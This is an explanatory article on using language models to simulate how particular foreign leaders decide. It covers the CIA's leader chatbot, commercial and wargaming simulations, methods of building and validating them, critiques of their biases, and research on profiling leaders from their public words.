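# Can language models simulate how particular foreign leaders decide?

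## What a simulated leader is and how one is built

A simulated leader is a language model set up to answer questions, or choose between courses of action, as a particular real leader would. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Intelligence services have long employed analysts to infer a foreign leader's beliefs and traits from speeches, writings and conduct without meeting the person, which specialists call at-a-distance profiling. An analyst can now question a simulated president and get a first-person reply within seconds, but it is much harder to find out how often such replies match what the real president later does.

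### The CIA's tool and others like it

The best-known example is a chatbot that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spent two years developing, described in The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report from January of that year. Analysts use it to question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It helps with the CIA's existing work of compiling profiles of leaders from spies' reports and public information to predict their behaviour. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the CIA had deployed the app, but the report includes no test of its accuracy and names no simulated leader whose answers a reader could check against events. Eight months earlier, in an interview that Fortune (2024) carried, Mulchandani had acknowledged flaws in generative AI, comparing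 it to a "crazy, drunk friend". The CIA also did not disclose what technology the chatbot runs on, whether contractors helped or how the agency protects the conversations, as Nover pointed out in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*.

Later news about the agency's use of AI concerns other work. In April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that "AI co-workers" would be part of all its analytic platforms within two years (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). The current director, John Ratcliffe, has said that the CIA cannot wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, July 2026).

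More detail is public about a research project that the CIA runs with In-Q-Tel, the non-profit venture fund it helped to found. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published in the agency's journal, describes war games in which language models play some of the parts, including historical foreign leaders. The paper does not connect this system with the analysts' chatbot, but it shows how people inside the same agency build such a character.

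Outside the agency, the analyst Kevin Modlin offers a model of China's leader Xi Jinping to clients in business, finance and national security, and the start-up Anadyr Horizon sells simulations of world leaders in crises. People in the field often call a simulation a digital twin if it is built from one real person's own data to predict that person's behaviour. Other projects simulate a government or a group. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game on Arctic defence that tried out AI as the adversary. Ynetnews' *The Ayatollah’s shadow* reported on simulated Iranian commanders, about two-thirds of whom preferred a military figure as successor to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei.

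Ynetnews' *60% of IRGC commanders don't believe Iran will win, AI analysis shows* covered simulated officers of Iran's Revolutionary Guard created by the company AskIt. Of the simulated officers, 30.3% answered that the war would end when national will prevailed, and 29.5% that it would end within months. These percentages describe a program's outputs, not the results of a poll. In this method, which researchers call silicon sampling, a model answers under many personas, and its answers replace a survey of real people.

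### Building one, step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to know how an invented President X would respond if a neighbour's navy blockaded the country's main port.

Building a simulated leader starts with a base model. During training, a computer shows the model billions of passages and adjusts its internal settings so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Given the opening "President X responded to the blockade by", a base model will continue the sentence, but the continuation may read like a news report, a thriller or a student essay, since its training text contained all of these. The model has learned about X only from what people have published. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in The Washington Times (2024), when her team was starting to build a model of Chinese decisions in war, that she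 did not know whether it would represent the people who make those decisions or only the material accessible on the internet.

Developers then train the base model further, on examples and ratings of good answers, until it behaves as a helpful assistant and responds to the analyst's question instead of merely continuing the text. This training also gives the model a manner of its own, usually polite and even-tempered, which any imitation of X has to overcome. Brennan and colleagues found that replies from Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on an ordinary laptop, often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even where this contradicted the character it was supposed to play. Replies from GPT-3.5, a larger model, did so less. Brennan and colleagues did not establish the cause, though assistant training is an obvious candidate. The risk is that a simulation of President X may propose talks because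 the underlying model tends to.

To turn the assistant into X, the builder writes a persona, the instructions and source material that specify whom the model should imitate. Brennan and colleagues took each historical leader's political leanings, leadership style and decision-making preferences from public sources such as Wikipedia. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes what the same system sends to the model at each turn: the persona, a history of the game so far, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The history can differ from player to player, so one leader may lack information that another has.

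Whoever writes X's persona might describe the president as a former naval officer who won office by promising never to give up the strait, or as the leader of a trading nation with six weeks of fuel in reserve. Both descriptions can be true, but they will probably produce different answers to the blockade, so the writer puts a theory of X into the persona. Leaving the description out doesn't solve this, even for famous people. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), a study of simulated legislators, found that additional information in the prompt helps to steer a model even when the politician is probably in its training data. It also found that models follow a persona better if they reason in open text before they pick from a list of options.

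Some researchers ask the model to act as an analyst rather than impersonate a leader. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the model plays an experienced geopolitical analyst. It receives background reading, country profiles and a list of past incidents, then decides for five governments at once. In each round, it makes one economic decision, one security and intelligence decision, and one diplomatic decision for each government. Under these instructions, the model gives an analyst's view of what a state would do, without needing to simulate anyone's personality.

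A persona of a few paragraphs cannot hold a whole career, so many builders add retrieval, which means looking up passages from the leader's record and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. In a common design, software cuts X's speeches, interviews and transcripts into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the analyst's question the same way and copies the passages with the closest lists into the prompt. A search on the blockade might find a rally speech in which X swore to sink any ship that closed the strait, but it can find what X told the cabinet during the last such scare only if somebody wrote that down and released it. Retrieval gives the simulation better evidence of what X has said in public, but it does not show whether X meant it.

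Builders sometimes go further and fine-tune the model, training it again on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that its internal settings change. This can take a lot of data. The makers of a model called Centaur trained it on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 participants in 160 psychology studies, according to Semafor's *New AI model aims to mimic human decision-making* (2025), and it captured behaviour in some situations outside its training. No head of government leaves that many recorded choices. X may have given a thousand speeches but faced only ten naval incidents in a lifetime, so fine-tuning on X's record will mostly teach the model how X talks.

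The last step is to run the same prompt many times. The model gives a probability to every possible next word and the software draws one at random, so the same prompt produces different replies. Suppose the analyst asks about the blockade 100 times, and the simulated leader sends a naval escort in 55 replies, offers talks in 30 and orders a missile strike in 15. The 55% is how often one model gives one kind of reply to one prompt. It can be read as a 55% chance that X will send an escort only if somebody has shown that such frequencies track X's conduct.

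In one experiment, Hogan and Brennen simulated the leaders of two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, in a dispute over a province. They gave each leader either a "dove" persona, with instructions to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk" persona, with instructions to pursue the national goal even if this required starting a war. They ran each pairing 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two doves, 4 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks. Hogan and Brennen argue that repeated runs can show how personality affects outcomes, but they warn against placing much trust in the raw probabilities.

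The warning is justified, partly because there were only twenty runs. By the usual 95% standard, 4 conflicts in 20 runs fits an underlying rate anywhere between about 6% and 44%. More runs would narrow that range, but the hawks' instructions would still mention starting a war, so the result shows a model following its persona and leaves open whether any real hawk would have fought. A moderator, also a language model, turned the two leaders' plans into a story of what happened next, so some of the wars may be due as much to the moderator as to the leaders.

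### Style, stated positions and decisions

A simulation can resemble its subject in style, in stated positions or in decisions. For President X, the style includes naval metaphors, one stated position is that the strait is sovereign water, and one decision is whether to send warships out of port. A builder can get the style and stated positions right from public text alone.

*Ask Xi Jinping about U.S. Trade* (Modlin, 2025) includes an answer in which all three appear together. China had just announced broad export restrictions on products containing rare earths, metals that high-technology and defence manufacturers need, and President Trump had threatened 100% tariffs in return. Modlin asked the simulated Xi how he planned to respond. The answer's style combines authentic Chinese Communist vocabulary (the "principal contradiction" in the dispute) with a management consultant's format (strengths,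 weaknesses, opportunities and threats). Its positions, which Xi's government has stated many times, are the leading role of the Party, economic security as a part of national security, and self-reliance in technology.

In the answer, the simulated Xi would keep the restrictions as his main means of pressure, widen them if necessary, and put tariffs on American farm products and liquefied natural gas. On 30 October 2025 the real Xi met Trump in South Korea, and China agreed to suspend the new restrictions for a year. The answer also recommended staying open to negotiations, but it gave no probability for any of its many actions, which makes it hard to say how wrong it was. The episode shows that an answer can reproduce a leader's doctrine well and still get the central decision wrong. One episode cannot settle how good the model is, though, and Modlin presents it as a research aid to use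 alongside other sources.

### How to measure the likeness

Researchers who test simulations rely on a few basic measures and checks, which the table applies to President X.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | How realistic a simulation looks to those who judge it | Former aides read the reply about the blockade and agree that it sounds like X |
| Predictive validity | How well a simulation's choices match what the real person later does | The simulation names X's actual response in 15 of the next 20 crises |
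| Base rate | The accuracy reached by always guessing the most common outcome | X met 8 of 10 past incidents with a protest note, so guessing "protest" every time scores 80% |
| Persistence | The forecast that the next decision will repeat the last one | X sent a protest note last time, so the forecast is another note |
| Correlation | A number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of values rise and fall together | On a ten-point scale of forcefulness, simulated and real responses climb and drop in step, giving a value near 1 |
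| Leakage | Information about the outcome reaching the model before it "predicts" that outcome | The training text includes news reports of how the blockade ended |

Face validity is the easiest of these to collect. After a war game in April 2025 with six human players, Brennan and colleagues reported an average rating of 4.25 out of 5 for the experience, and every player who answered the survey agreed that the AI assistant "seemed accurate". The assistants in that game had general temperaments such as Pacifist and Aggressor, and the scenario's countries had fictional names, so no one could have checked the assistants against a real decision. The players' approval is useful to a designer of war games but has no bearing on prediction.

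Measuring predictive validity requires a baseline as well as a score. A simulation that is right in 15 crises out of 20 has an accuracy of 75%, but someone who knew only that X usually sends protest notes could expect 80% by guessing "protest" every time. Persistence, which predicts the same decision as last time, is another simple baseline, and a strong one where leaders tend to repeat themselves. A high score can also hide important errors. Always guessing "protest" misses both occasions on which X used force, which are the ones a navy most wants to predict. Correlation doesn't detect a constant error. If the simulated X is exactly three points too forceful in every crisis, the correlation is 1, but the simulation may still predict a missile strike where the real X sends a note.

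Leakage can make all of these figures look better than they should. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Yom Kippur War* asked, fifty years after the event, how ChatGPT might have analysed the war of 1973. Any such exercise uses a model trained on half a century of writing about the surprise attack. The same problem affects Snow Globe's link to a collection of 496 historical crises, which is useful for setting up games but risky as a source of test questions. Changing the names and dates only partly helps, because a model may recognise a famous crisis from its outline. Retrieval can also leak the outcome if the stored record includes a speech that X gave after the blockade was over. The safest test uses future decisions. The builder fixes the model and its sources, writes down the prediction, and waits for the leader to act.

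## Three views of what the simulations are good for

Whether a simulated leader has to pass such a test depends on what its users want from it. Some want forecasts of the leader's decisions. Others want an opponent to practise against, which only has to be plausible. Sceptics think that in either case the simulations give planners false beliefs about the leader.

### Prediction

Anadyr Horizon, a start-up that sells simulations of leaders in crises, says its simulations can predict events. Its software, North Star, puts digital twins of world leaders into a scenario and simulates how they react to events such as new economic sanctions. NDTV's *Ex-Harvard Professor Says His AI Can Predict The Next War* (2025) reports that a twin can account for a leader's lack of sleep. The company says that running the twins thousands of times gives probabilities of war. Arvid Bell, its chief executive and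 a former Harvard lecturer, has suggested that such a tool might have given President Kennedy six months to deal with the Soviet missiles in Cuba instead of 13 days.

The case for prediction begins with the large public record that leaders create. Garely, in *Has China cloned your congressman?*, argues that politicians have spent their careers publishing the training data for their own replicas in votes, speeches, tweets and press releases. Heads of government add decades of interviews and summit statements, more than one analyst can read. William Burns, CIA director until January 2025, said that better models had helped the agency's analysts "digest the avalanche of open-source information", The Star reported.

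A large record is useful only if a model can work out from it how the person decides. According to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), language models have learned general models of human decision-making from text on many subjects, so a builder can simulate a particular situation by supplying the right context, without further training. That paper simulates whole populations. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm and Chen (2025) apply a similar idea to individuals. They gave language models access to each member's tweets and argue that the result qualifies as a digital twin of Congress, with generated tweets that can help predict roll-call votes.

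Bell's argument also depends on how leaders affect one another. In Anadyr Horizon's May 2026 announcement of a new subscription, Bell said that most institutions fail because they misjudge how decisions will cascade under pressure, not because they lack information. For example, an expert on President X may judge correctly that X wants to avoid war, but miss that X's naval escort will lead the neighbour's leader to lay mines, which X cannot ignore. A simulation that includes both leaders can follow this sequence.

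Errors also compound over a sequence of decisions. If a simulation gets each decision right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets five in a row right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Anadyr could reply that its clients need the chance of war rather than the exact path to it, and that mistakes on different paths may cancel out, though not if they all err in the same direction.

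Garely sets a lower bar for success. A twin only has to predict the politician slightly better than the lobbyist, diplomat or intelligence officer who would otherwise do the job. That is a fair standard, but a slight advantage is very hard to detect. Suppose the best human interpreter of President X is right 60% of the time and the twin 65%. By the usual statistical standards, it takes more than 700 predictions to tell those two rates apart reliably, and no president faces that many crises of the same kind, such as naval blockades.

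Anadyr Horizon has published far too little to show any advantage. Its announcement lists three successes "in controlled simulations": how the Iran crisis escalated, the core dynamics of Russia's invasion of Ukraine 75 days in advance, and a ship seizure off Cuba days before it happened. The announcement gives no probabilities and no count of the scenarios that never came true, and a system that generates enough scenarios will describe some real events in advance.

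The timing of the Ukraine claim is also a problem, because 75 days before the invasion was 11 December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. Red Horizon, the method the company says it built its system on, began as a Harvard exercise for training officers and diplomats. According to Harvard's Davis Center, seventeen designers, case writers and other researchers spent a year analysing how the United States, China, Russia and other actors make political decisions. If the exercise did produce a forecast of the invasion, the forecast probably came from well-briefed people rather than digital twins.

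Supporters of prediction acknowledge many of its difficulties. Garely accepts that politicians are inconsistent, that events change their incentives, and that a machine trained on public data will reproduce the image that a politician and a team of advisers have manufactured, but argues that polls, focus groups and intelligence profiles are useful despite similar flaws. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, describes state leaders' decisions as sometimes random, impulsive or opportunistic, and their intentions as hard to deduce even with high-quality classified intelligence. SCSP still recommends that the United States and Britain prepare the data for an eventual "integrated simulation" of the forces that threaten or stabilise countries.

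### Rehearsal

Wargame designers ask less of the simulations. In a war game, people take the roles of decision-makers in an invented crisis, and a red team plays the adversary. Good red teams are expensive and hard to scale, as NSI, the National Security Institute at George Mason University, points out, and the experts on them have their own biases. Games also take so much work to run that players seldom get a second attempt. In Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025), staff of a new lab at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) describe games in which AI agents would play staff advisers or enemy leaders, and players who made an unrealistic move could go back a turn and try another. In *Generative Wargaming*, APL promises games in days instead of months, with dozens of alternative futures to analyse.

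The argument for rehearsal is that the people in an exercise learn from it. NSI judges a simulated adversary by whether it is credible and specific enough to force the hard choices that a human red team would. In its Arctic game, the AI playing Russia invented a legal framework for the Russian presence in disputed waters, and NATO officers had to debate how to answer a claim with no real legal basis. Officers who have had that debate know more about where the allies disagree, even if Russia would never make the claim.

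Simulations may also generate moves that planners had not considered. Planners need a list of every dangerous move, not just the one a forecaster would call most likely. Suppose a simulated President X produces ten responses to the blockade, and the planners had already thought of all of them except a cyberattack on the neighbour's ports. If the real X then orders the cyberattack, the exercise was well worth running even though the other nine responses were wrong.

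Brennan and colleagues even count hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods, as a benefit here, because a game needs invented events that fit its fictional world. Three-quarters of the participants in their survey said that an AI assistant had suggested an option they had not considered. The game had only six players, so that must mean three people out of four. The assistants were also advising the players, not playing the enemy, and a foreign leader might never adopt an idea that is new to a player.

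Supporters of using the simulations for rehearsal are open about their limits. Kevin Mather, who heads the APL lab, told Defense News that "we won't remotely claim" that AI players make optimal decisions. His phrase "70% to 80% solutions" is a rough description of results good enough to speed up human learning, not a measured accuracy. NSI says a simulated adversary's accuracy is inherently difficult to validate. It also reports that off-the-shelf models tend towards "consensus-style outputs" and that its own prompt gave no guidance on how Vladimir Putin personally makes decisions.

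Users of these simulations can easily slip from rehearsal into prediction. NSI concludes that AI red teams can bring out the trade-offs that decision-makers "are likely to face in a real crisis", which is a claim about the future. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) plans to create adversary personas "to model how future conflicts might play out". Even pure practice needs some accuracy. If a navy rehearses twenty times against a simulated President X who always backs down after a show of force, it may be unprepared for how the real president responds.

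### Misleading simulations

Sceptics point out that a simulation can sound convincing even when its answers are poorly grounded. In the NSI game, the AI based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety treaty. The Latvian defence attaché pointed out that the treaty provides for no such zones, but most people would have let the claim pass.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a category error to treat a contest between language models as a war game, because the contest produces data about models. They describe a war game as a method for studying human judgement under uncertainty and pressure. Its players bring professional habits and tolerances for risk that they may never have put into words, and much of what analysts learn comes from asking them afterwards why they acted as they did.

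The data may also be skewed toward threats and resolve. Panda and Reddie argue that the literature on nuclear strategy covers these much more than how to end a limited nuclear war or tolerate a defeat. Deterrence works only if adversaries believe the threats, so governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record may therefore mistake bluffs for real intentions. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible, but acknowledge that nobody can be certain how models weigh such material.

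Other distortions come from the model's own leanings, which can pull different leaders towards the same answer. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* found that simulated members leaned to the centre-left, both in their predicted votes and in how well they kept to a persona's position when the researchers altered the debate. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, tested language models on 400 scenarios with more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. Every model was more likely to advise the United States, Britain and France to escalate than to advise Russia or China to do so. The models were giving advice, not imitating anyone, but a simulated Putin built on one of them could show the same reluctance to escalate.

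Instead of an average, a model may return the best-known fact about its subject. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran Napoleonic war games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They describe this as reciting rather than reasoning. A planner gains little from a simulated leader who repeats history, because a new crisis will differ from past ones.

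Running the simulation again does not remove errors of this kind, which is a serious problem for the idea that thousands of runs yield a probability of war. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with the butcher's thumb on it, where a hundred weighings give a very precise wrong answer. Suppose the simulated President X sends a naval escort in 55% of runs, when the real chance is 20%. The margin of error falls from about 10 percentage points either way after 100 runs to about 1 point after 10,000, but the estimate is still 55%. Only a comparison with something outside the model can reveal the 35-point error.

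Small changes in the prompt can also change a model's answers. Max Lamparth, a researcher at Stanford, told The Washington Times that a few words of gibberish can make a pacifist model escalate. League and Dawson cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that when a country tightly controls its press, models give answers friendlier to its regime if prompted in its language. Two analysts who question a simulated Xi Jinping, one in English and the other in Mandarin, may therefore get different answers. Models usually sound confident in either language, so neither analyst would notice the effect from the reply alone.

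The sceptics also make concessions. Panda and Reddie expect language models to be very useful for writing scenarios, analysing the notes from a game, and serving as "red team assistants" that help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. That last use is close to rehearsal, but a person still decides what the adversary does. League and Dawson agree that games played only by models reveal more about models than about how people would fight. But they want to judge AI players against human players rather than against perfection, because human players have quirks that no experiment can fully control. Researchers can run hundreds of AI games in hours and change the model, vendor or prompt to see which biases change. CSIS thinks that careful instructions and fine-tuning could reduce the biases it found.

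### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six points, and evidence can bear on all of them.

Predicting a leader's decisions from public statements depends on a steady link between what leaders say and what they later do. But leaders also speak to deter enemies, reassure allies and win votes, and sceptics expect a simulation to treat such statements as sincere. The link could be strong on some subjects and weak on others. For example, a leader's speeches on fisheries may be a good guide to policy even if the same leader's threats to sink ships are not.

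It is also unclear whether a persona captures the individual leader or only the office. Much of what a simulated president does may follow from leading a trading nation with one main port. A simple check is to replace the president's persona with a predecessor's and ask the same questions. If the forecasts are just as accurate, the simulation reflects the country's position and little that is specific to the president.

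The three views also differ on realism. NSI relied on experts to judge how plausible its simulated Russia was, as a substitute for real Russian adversaries. Supporters of rehearsal can accept plausibility as the goal, but anyone who wants forecasts has to show that the simulations experts find realistic are also the accurate ones. Sceptics suspect that realism makes matters worse, because people are less likely to check a convincing simulation.

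Panda and Reddie think the training text helps to explain why models escalate in nuclear crises, while League and Dawson suspect the design of the games. In League and Dawson's small trial, the models avoided war until the researchers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, but there were too few runs to separate the explanations. Better instructions may solve the problem if the game design is at fault, but if the training text is at fault, the model will tend to escalate in every crisis it simulates. In either case, a language model does not get tired or fear for its life, so its simulation of a sleepless, frightened president depends on what people have written about such states.

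Even an accurate simulation might add nothing to ordinary forecasting. The alternatives include human experts, simple rules such as predicting no change, and the same language model asked what the leader will do without being given a persona. The last comparison matters most for simulated leaders because it isolates what the impersonation contributes. A simulation that predicts no better than the model without a persona can still be useful to a wargame designer, but a company that sells probabilities of war needs it to predict better.

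Finally, the views differ on whether users can allow for a simulation's errors. Benjamin Jensen, a CSIS researcher who favours using AI in war games, warned in Army Times of strategic analysis reduced to "Here is what an LLM said". Supporters of prediction and supporters of rehearsal both assume that a trained user will treat the output as one input among several. But a general warning that the simulation is flawed does little to help that user correct its errors. An analyst can correct for a simulated leader who is always too forceful by the same amount. If the simulated leader is too forceful in some crises and too cautious in others, the analyst has to know which kind of crisis this is before the real leader acts.

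## What a leader's public words reveal about decisions

Simulations of leaders rely mostly on public text, so they can predict decisions only if that text carries information about how the leader decides. At-a-distance profiling depends on the same condition, which political psychologists studied for decades before language models existed. They developed ways to score leaders' beliefs and traits from their speeches, and in a few cases they could check public words against secret recordings.

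### Profiling before language models

In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer to profile Adolf Hitler. Langer's team worked from Hitler's writings and speeches and from interviews with people who had known him, and judged that he would most likely kill himself. During the Cold War the psychiatrist Jerrold Post set up a CIA unit that wrote such profiles. President Carter read its profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat before the 1978 Camp David talks.

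Langer was right about the suicide, but one correct prediction is little evidence that the method works. Profiles like his relied on little evidence and on their authors' judgement, so another analyst could have read the same material differently. Academic researchers wanted methods that others could repeat. *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, a handbook that Post edited, covers both clinical portraits and methods that measure a leader's language, including Margaret Hermann's leadership trait analysis.

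Hermann's method scores seven traits: belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, conceptual complexity, self-confidence, focus on tasks, distrust of others, and bias towards one's own group. Each score is a proportion between 0 and 1. For conceptual complexity, software counts words such as "possibility" and "approximately", which suggest nuance, and words such as "absolutely" and "certainly", which don't. The score is the first group's share of the words counted.

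*Profiling Far‐Right Populist Women Leaders* (Müller and Ehrnst, 2026) applied the method to 283 speeches and press conferences by Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni, Alice Weidel and male politicians from their parties, and compared the results with a sample of 284 world leaders. Weidel's distrust score was 2.48 standard deviations above the world average (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), but only 0.37 above the average for the men in her party.

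A leader's profile can change with the comparison group. Meloni's self-confidence was 0.71 standard deviations above the average for world leaders and 2.04 above the average for 52 American women leaders. Kesgin and McCormick compiled the American sample because the field's benchmarks are so male-centric (*Introducing the American Women Political Leaders' Operational Codes Dataset*, 2025). The world average comes from the makers of the software, who do not disclose which leaders are in their sample. A builder who writes "highly self-confident" into a persona therefore needs to know which group the profiler compared the leader with.

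### Scoring the verbs in a speech

Operational code analysis studies a leader's beliefs about politics rather than personality traits. Nathan Leites began it after the Second World War, when the US government wanted help understanding how the Bolsheviks negotiated. Alexander George later reorganised Leites's sprawling study into ten questions. Five are philosophical, such as whether political life is essentially harmonious or full of conflict, and five are instrumental, such as how to pursue goals most effectively.

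Analysts at first answered George's questions by reading whatever they could find. A group led by Stephen Walker then devised a way to compute the answers from verbs, which Dyson and Parent (2017), in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, used to profile Vladimir Putin. Software picks out verbs that express an action by one party towards another. It records whether the actor is "self" (the leader or the leader's state) or "other", and places the verb on a scale:

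- **+3** for a reward, **+2** for a promise, **+1** for an appeal or support
- **−1** for opposition or resistance, **−2** for a threat, **−3** for a punishment

Deeds score further from zero than words because they have greater consequences. But two of the most important measures, P-1 and I-1, use only whether a score is positive or negative. P-1, the first philosophical belief, measures how friendly or hostile the leader thinks others are. I-1, the first instrumental belief, measures how cooperative the leader's own approach is.

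P-1 = (positive verbs about others − negative verbs about others) ÷ all scored verbs about others

I-1 = (positive verbs about self − negative verbs about self) ÷ all scored verbs about self

Both run from −1 (entirely hostile) to +1 (entirely cooperative). Here is how they work on a short speech by President X about the blockade.

| Sentence | Actor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The neighbour threatens our port." | Other | −2 |
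| "Its navy has seized our tanker." | Other | −3 |
| "Its ministers oppose talks." | Other | −1 |
| "The United Nations supports our claim." | Other | +1 |
| "We support a peace conference." | Self | +1 |
| "We promise the neighbour cheap fuel." | Self | +2 |
| "We have freed its captured sailors." | Self | +3 |
| "We have sunk its minelayer." | Self | −3 |

One of the four verbs about others is positive and three are negative, so P-1 = (1 − 3) ÷ 4 = −0.5. The verbs about self give I-1 = (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = +0.5. In this speech, X describes a hostile world and a mostly cooperative approach to it.

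If X had merely opposed the minelayer instead of sinking it, I-1 would still be +0.5. A companion score, I-2, accounts for intensity by averaging the values and dividing by 3. It is 0.25 for the speech above and 0.42 for the milder version. But all these scores describe X's account of events, and X has a strong incentive to present the country as the reasonable party.

Dyson and Parent's collection of Putin's speeches and interviews contains more than a million words on 13 foreign-policy topics, from the start of his acting presidency to the end of 2016. His average P-1 was 0.48, the same as the average for eleven mainstream leaders of the period, while five leaders of "rogue" states averaged 0.15. The main exception was terrorism, on which Putin was consistently and extremely hostile.

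The timing of Putin's hostility towards the West matters more for prediction. His P-1 score, which is higher when a leader sees the political world as friendlier, averaged 0.54 on the United States, the European Union and NATO before 2014 and 0.22 from 2014 to 2016. Dyson and Parent divided the speeches at the date of the intervention in Ukraine and found that the hostile shift came after it. They conclude that Putin acted as an opportunist and later used NATO expansion as a justification. But a strategist who kept quiet until the operation began might have left the same pattern. Either way, the scores would not have helped anyone predict the intervention, and a simulated Putin based on the same speeches might not have helped either.

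### Language models as scorers

Müller and Ehrnst's software still works from fixed dictionaries of words and phrases. A language model can take the whole sentence into account, and often interprets political text very well. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, report that models locate policy positions in texts better than human experts do.

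Models can also score leaders' personality traits from their public words. In *Measuring Politicians' Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*, Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025) looked for signs of agency, the drive to get ahead, and communion, the drive to get along, in speeches, interviews and social media posts by leading German politicians. Prompted models such as DeepSeek-V3 did better than older methods that learn from labelled examples, in tests that included comparison with human coders' labels.

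Political event coding, which sorts reports of who did what to whom, resembles operational code scoring. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to identify the source and target of an action, then decide whether it is verbal or physical and cooperative or hostile. Four models that could look up the coding rules scored between 0.55 and 0.67 out of 1 on a task with fifteen labels, such as "threaten", "sanction" and "assault". They scored between 0.77 and 0.85 on another dataset with only two labels. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that a model could compute P-1 more reliably than the finer scores that depend on telling a threat from a punishment.

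A model's reading of a text can match that of human readers and still be wrong about the person who produced it. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) checked models' inferences against people's known scores on a short personality questionnaire, which is a much harder test than matching another reader's impression. For the item "has an active imagination", even the best model's inferences correlated at only 0.15 with the known answers. That is a single item, however, and a head of government leaves far more text than an ordinary conversation provides.

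Birkenmaier and Lechner explain why the two tests can give different results. Everything a politician says in public reflects both personality and strategic self-presentation, and nobody can determine how much each contributes to a given statement. Birkenmaier and Lechner can accept this because they want to measure the image that voters see, but it is a serious problem for anyone predicting decisions. Reading public text more skillfully does not solve it.

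### Comparing public with private statements

Researchers who score speeches assume that a leader's words are related to the leader's thoughts, and that those thoughts are related to actions. They can test the first assumption only where a record of private conversation survives.

Saddam Hussein left recordings of what he said in private. In January 1981, exasperated after a confused series of calls with his general staff, he ordered that all telephone calls be recorded from then on. He also taped meetings, partly to hold ministers to their promises, and did not expect outsiders ever to hear the tapes. US forces found thousands of recordings after invading Iraq in 2003. In 2014, Dyson and a co-author published a comparison of 58,000 words that Saddam spoke in private with 330,000 words from his public speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000.

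The comparison scored Saddam's public and private speech on four measures: P-1 (how friendly or hostile he thought the political world was), I-1 (how cooperative or conflictual his own strategy was), belief in control over events, and conceptual complexity. Each measure was scored for his speech as a whole and for what he said about the United States, Iran and Israel, which made 16 pairs of public and private scores. In 13 pairs, both scores fell on the same side of the average for a reference group of world leaders. The two scores were also within one standard deviation of each other in 13 pairs. Saddam was hostile both in public and in private, so an analyst who dismissed his speeches as theatre would have been wrong about his general outlook.

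The three widest gaps between Saddam's public and private statements all concerned the United States. His I-1 towards America was 0.37 in public, meaning about 69% of the scored verbs describing Iraq's own actions were cooperative, and −0.14 in private, or about 43%. In private he also described the United States as less hostile and discussed it in less black-and-white terms. American analysts relying on his speeches would therefore have been most wrong about Iraq's approach to their own country.

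That result needs some caution because the private material on the United States came to only about 7,000 words. Trait scores settle after roughly 20,000 to 40,000 words, according to research by Michael Young that Müller and Ehrnst cite. Saddam may also have performed for his advisers as well as for crowds, in which case even the tapes don't show what he thought.

John F. Kennedy also taped meetings. Jonathan Renshon's *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009) compared Kennedy's public and private operational codes and found that his public statements were a fair guide to his private beliefs. Dyson and Parent cite it as support for using speeches. Yet verb scores from the Cuban missile crisis show that Kennedy was belligerent in private at first, and that his beliefs shifted as the crisis went on. A leader's public and private words can agree over a whole presidency and still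 diverge during a crisis, when a prediction would be most valuable.

These studies test only the link between leaders' words and their beliefs. A leader may detest a neighbouring state for decades and never attack it, because an attack would fail or the losses would be too great. George described operational code beliefs as one group of causes among many. Knowing that Saddam saw a hostile world helps an analyst understand him, but it is not enough to predict whether he will invade another country in a particular month.

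### What the public record leaves out

Much of what determines decisions in a crisis never appears in a speech. President X's choice about the blockade may depend on a naval report that half the escort ships cannot sail, or on an adviser's assurance that the neighbour is bluffing. Dyson and Parent admit that an opportunist like Putin is hard to predict without knowing the exact circumstances he faces, or thinks he faces. X may not even make the decision. Hermann and Preston note that within a single government the person or group with the final say often changes over time and from issue to issue.

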